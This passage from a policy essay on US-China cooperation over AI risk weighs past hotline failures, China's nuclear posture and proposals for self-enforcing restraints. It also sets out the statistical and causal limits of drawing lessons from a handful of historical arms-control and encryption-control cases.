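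The paper has Chinese and Western contributors, which is a modest form of such cooperation. Shih and colleagues do not present any arrangement as ready for adoption. They write that finding practical ones will take more research, testing and engagement with officials and companies, and that more capable AI systems may require more ambitious approaches to managing risk.

Hotlines between the United States and China have failed in past crises. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a military telephone link unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. A hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei has welcomed, could fail in the same way unless both governments kept it separate from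 other disputes.

China's nuclear policy is another reason for caution. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and that this is the closer parallel to AI. If so, China is more likely to accept a pause once its developers have nearly caught up. But in Gan's model, a pause is harder to sustain at that point.

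*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, rejects a pause as politically unrealistic. It recommends restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over decisions to kill. These would be easier to maintain because no country would gain by cheating. For the same reason, they would not address the hardest problem, that a developer may gain by building a dangerous system first.

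### What five cases cannot prove

Three cases are too few to show how often time-limited restraint succeeds. Of the test moratorium, New START and the Iran deal, only New START reached its planned end. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such agreements that run to term would be about 1% to 91%. They are not random, because all three are well-known agreements, which tend to involve powerful states and dramatic failures.

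The outcomes also had several causes. The NPT coincided with American alliances that protected many countries without nuclear weapons, and the moratorium ended during the Berlin crisis. Nobody can observe what would have happened without either agreement. Programmes that inspectors never found are also missing from the record, so the known violations understate how often governments cheated.

Four of the five agreements restrained governments and their weapons, and encryption is the only case in which private companies sold the restricted product worldwide. Those companies lobbied against the controls because foreign competitors were taking their customers, and the government gave way within a decade. AI developers have far more money at stake, but some of their leaders are asking for restraint, unlike those of software companies in the 1990s.
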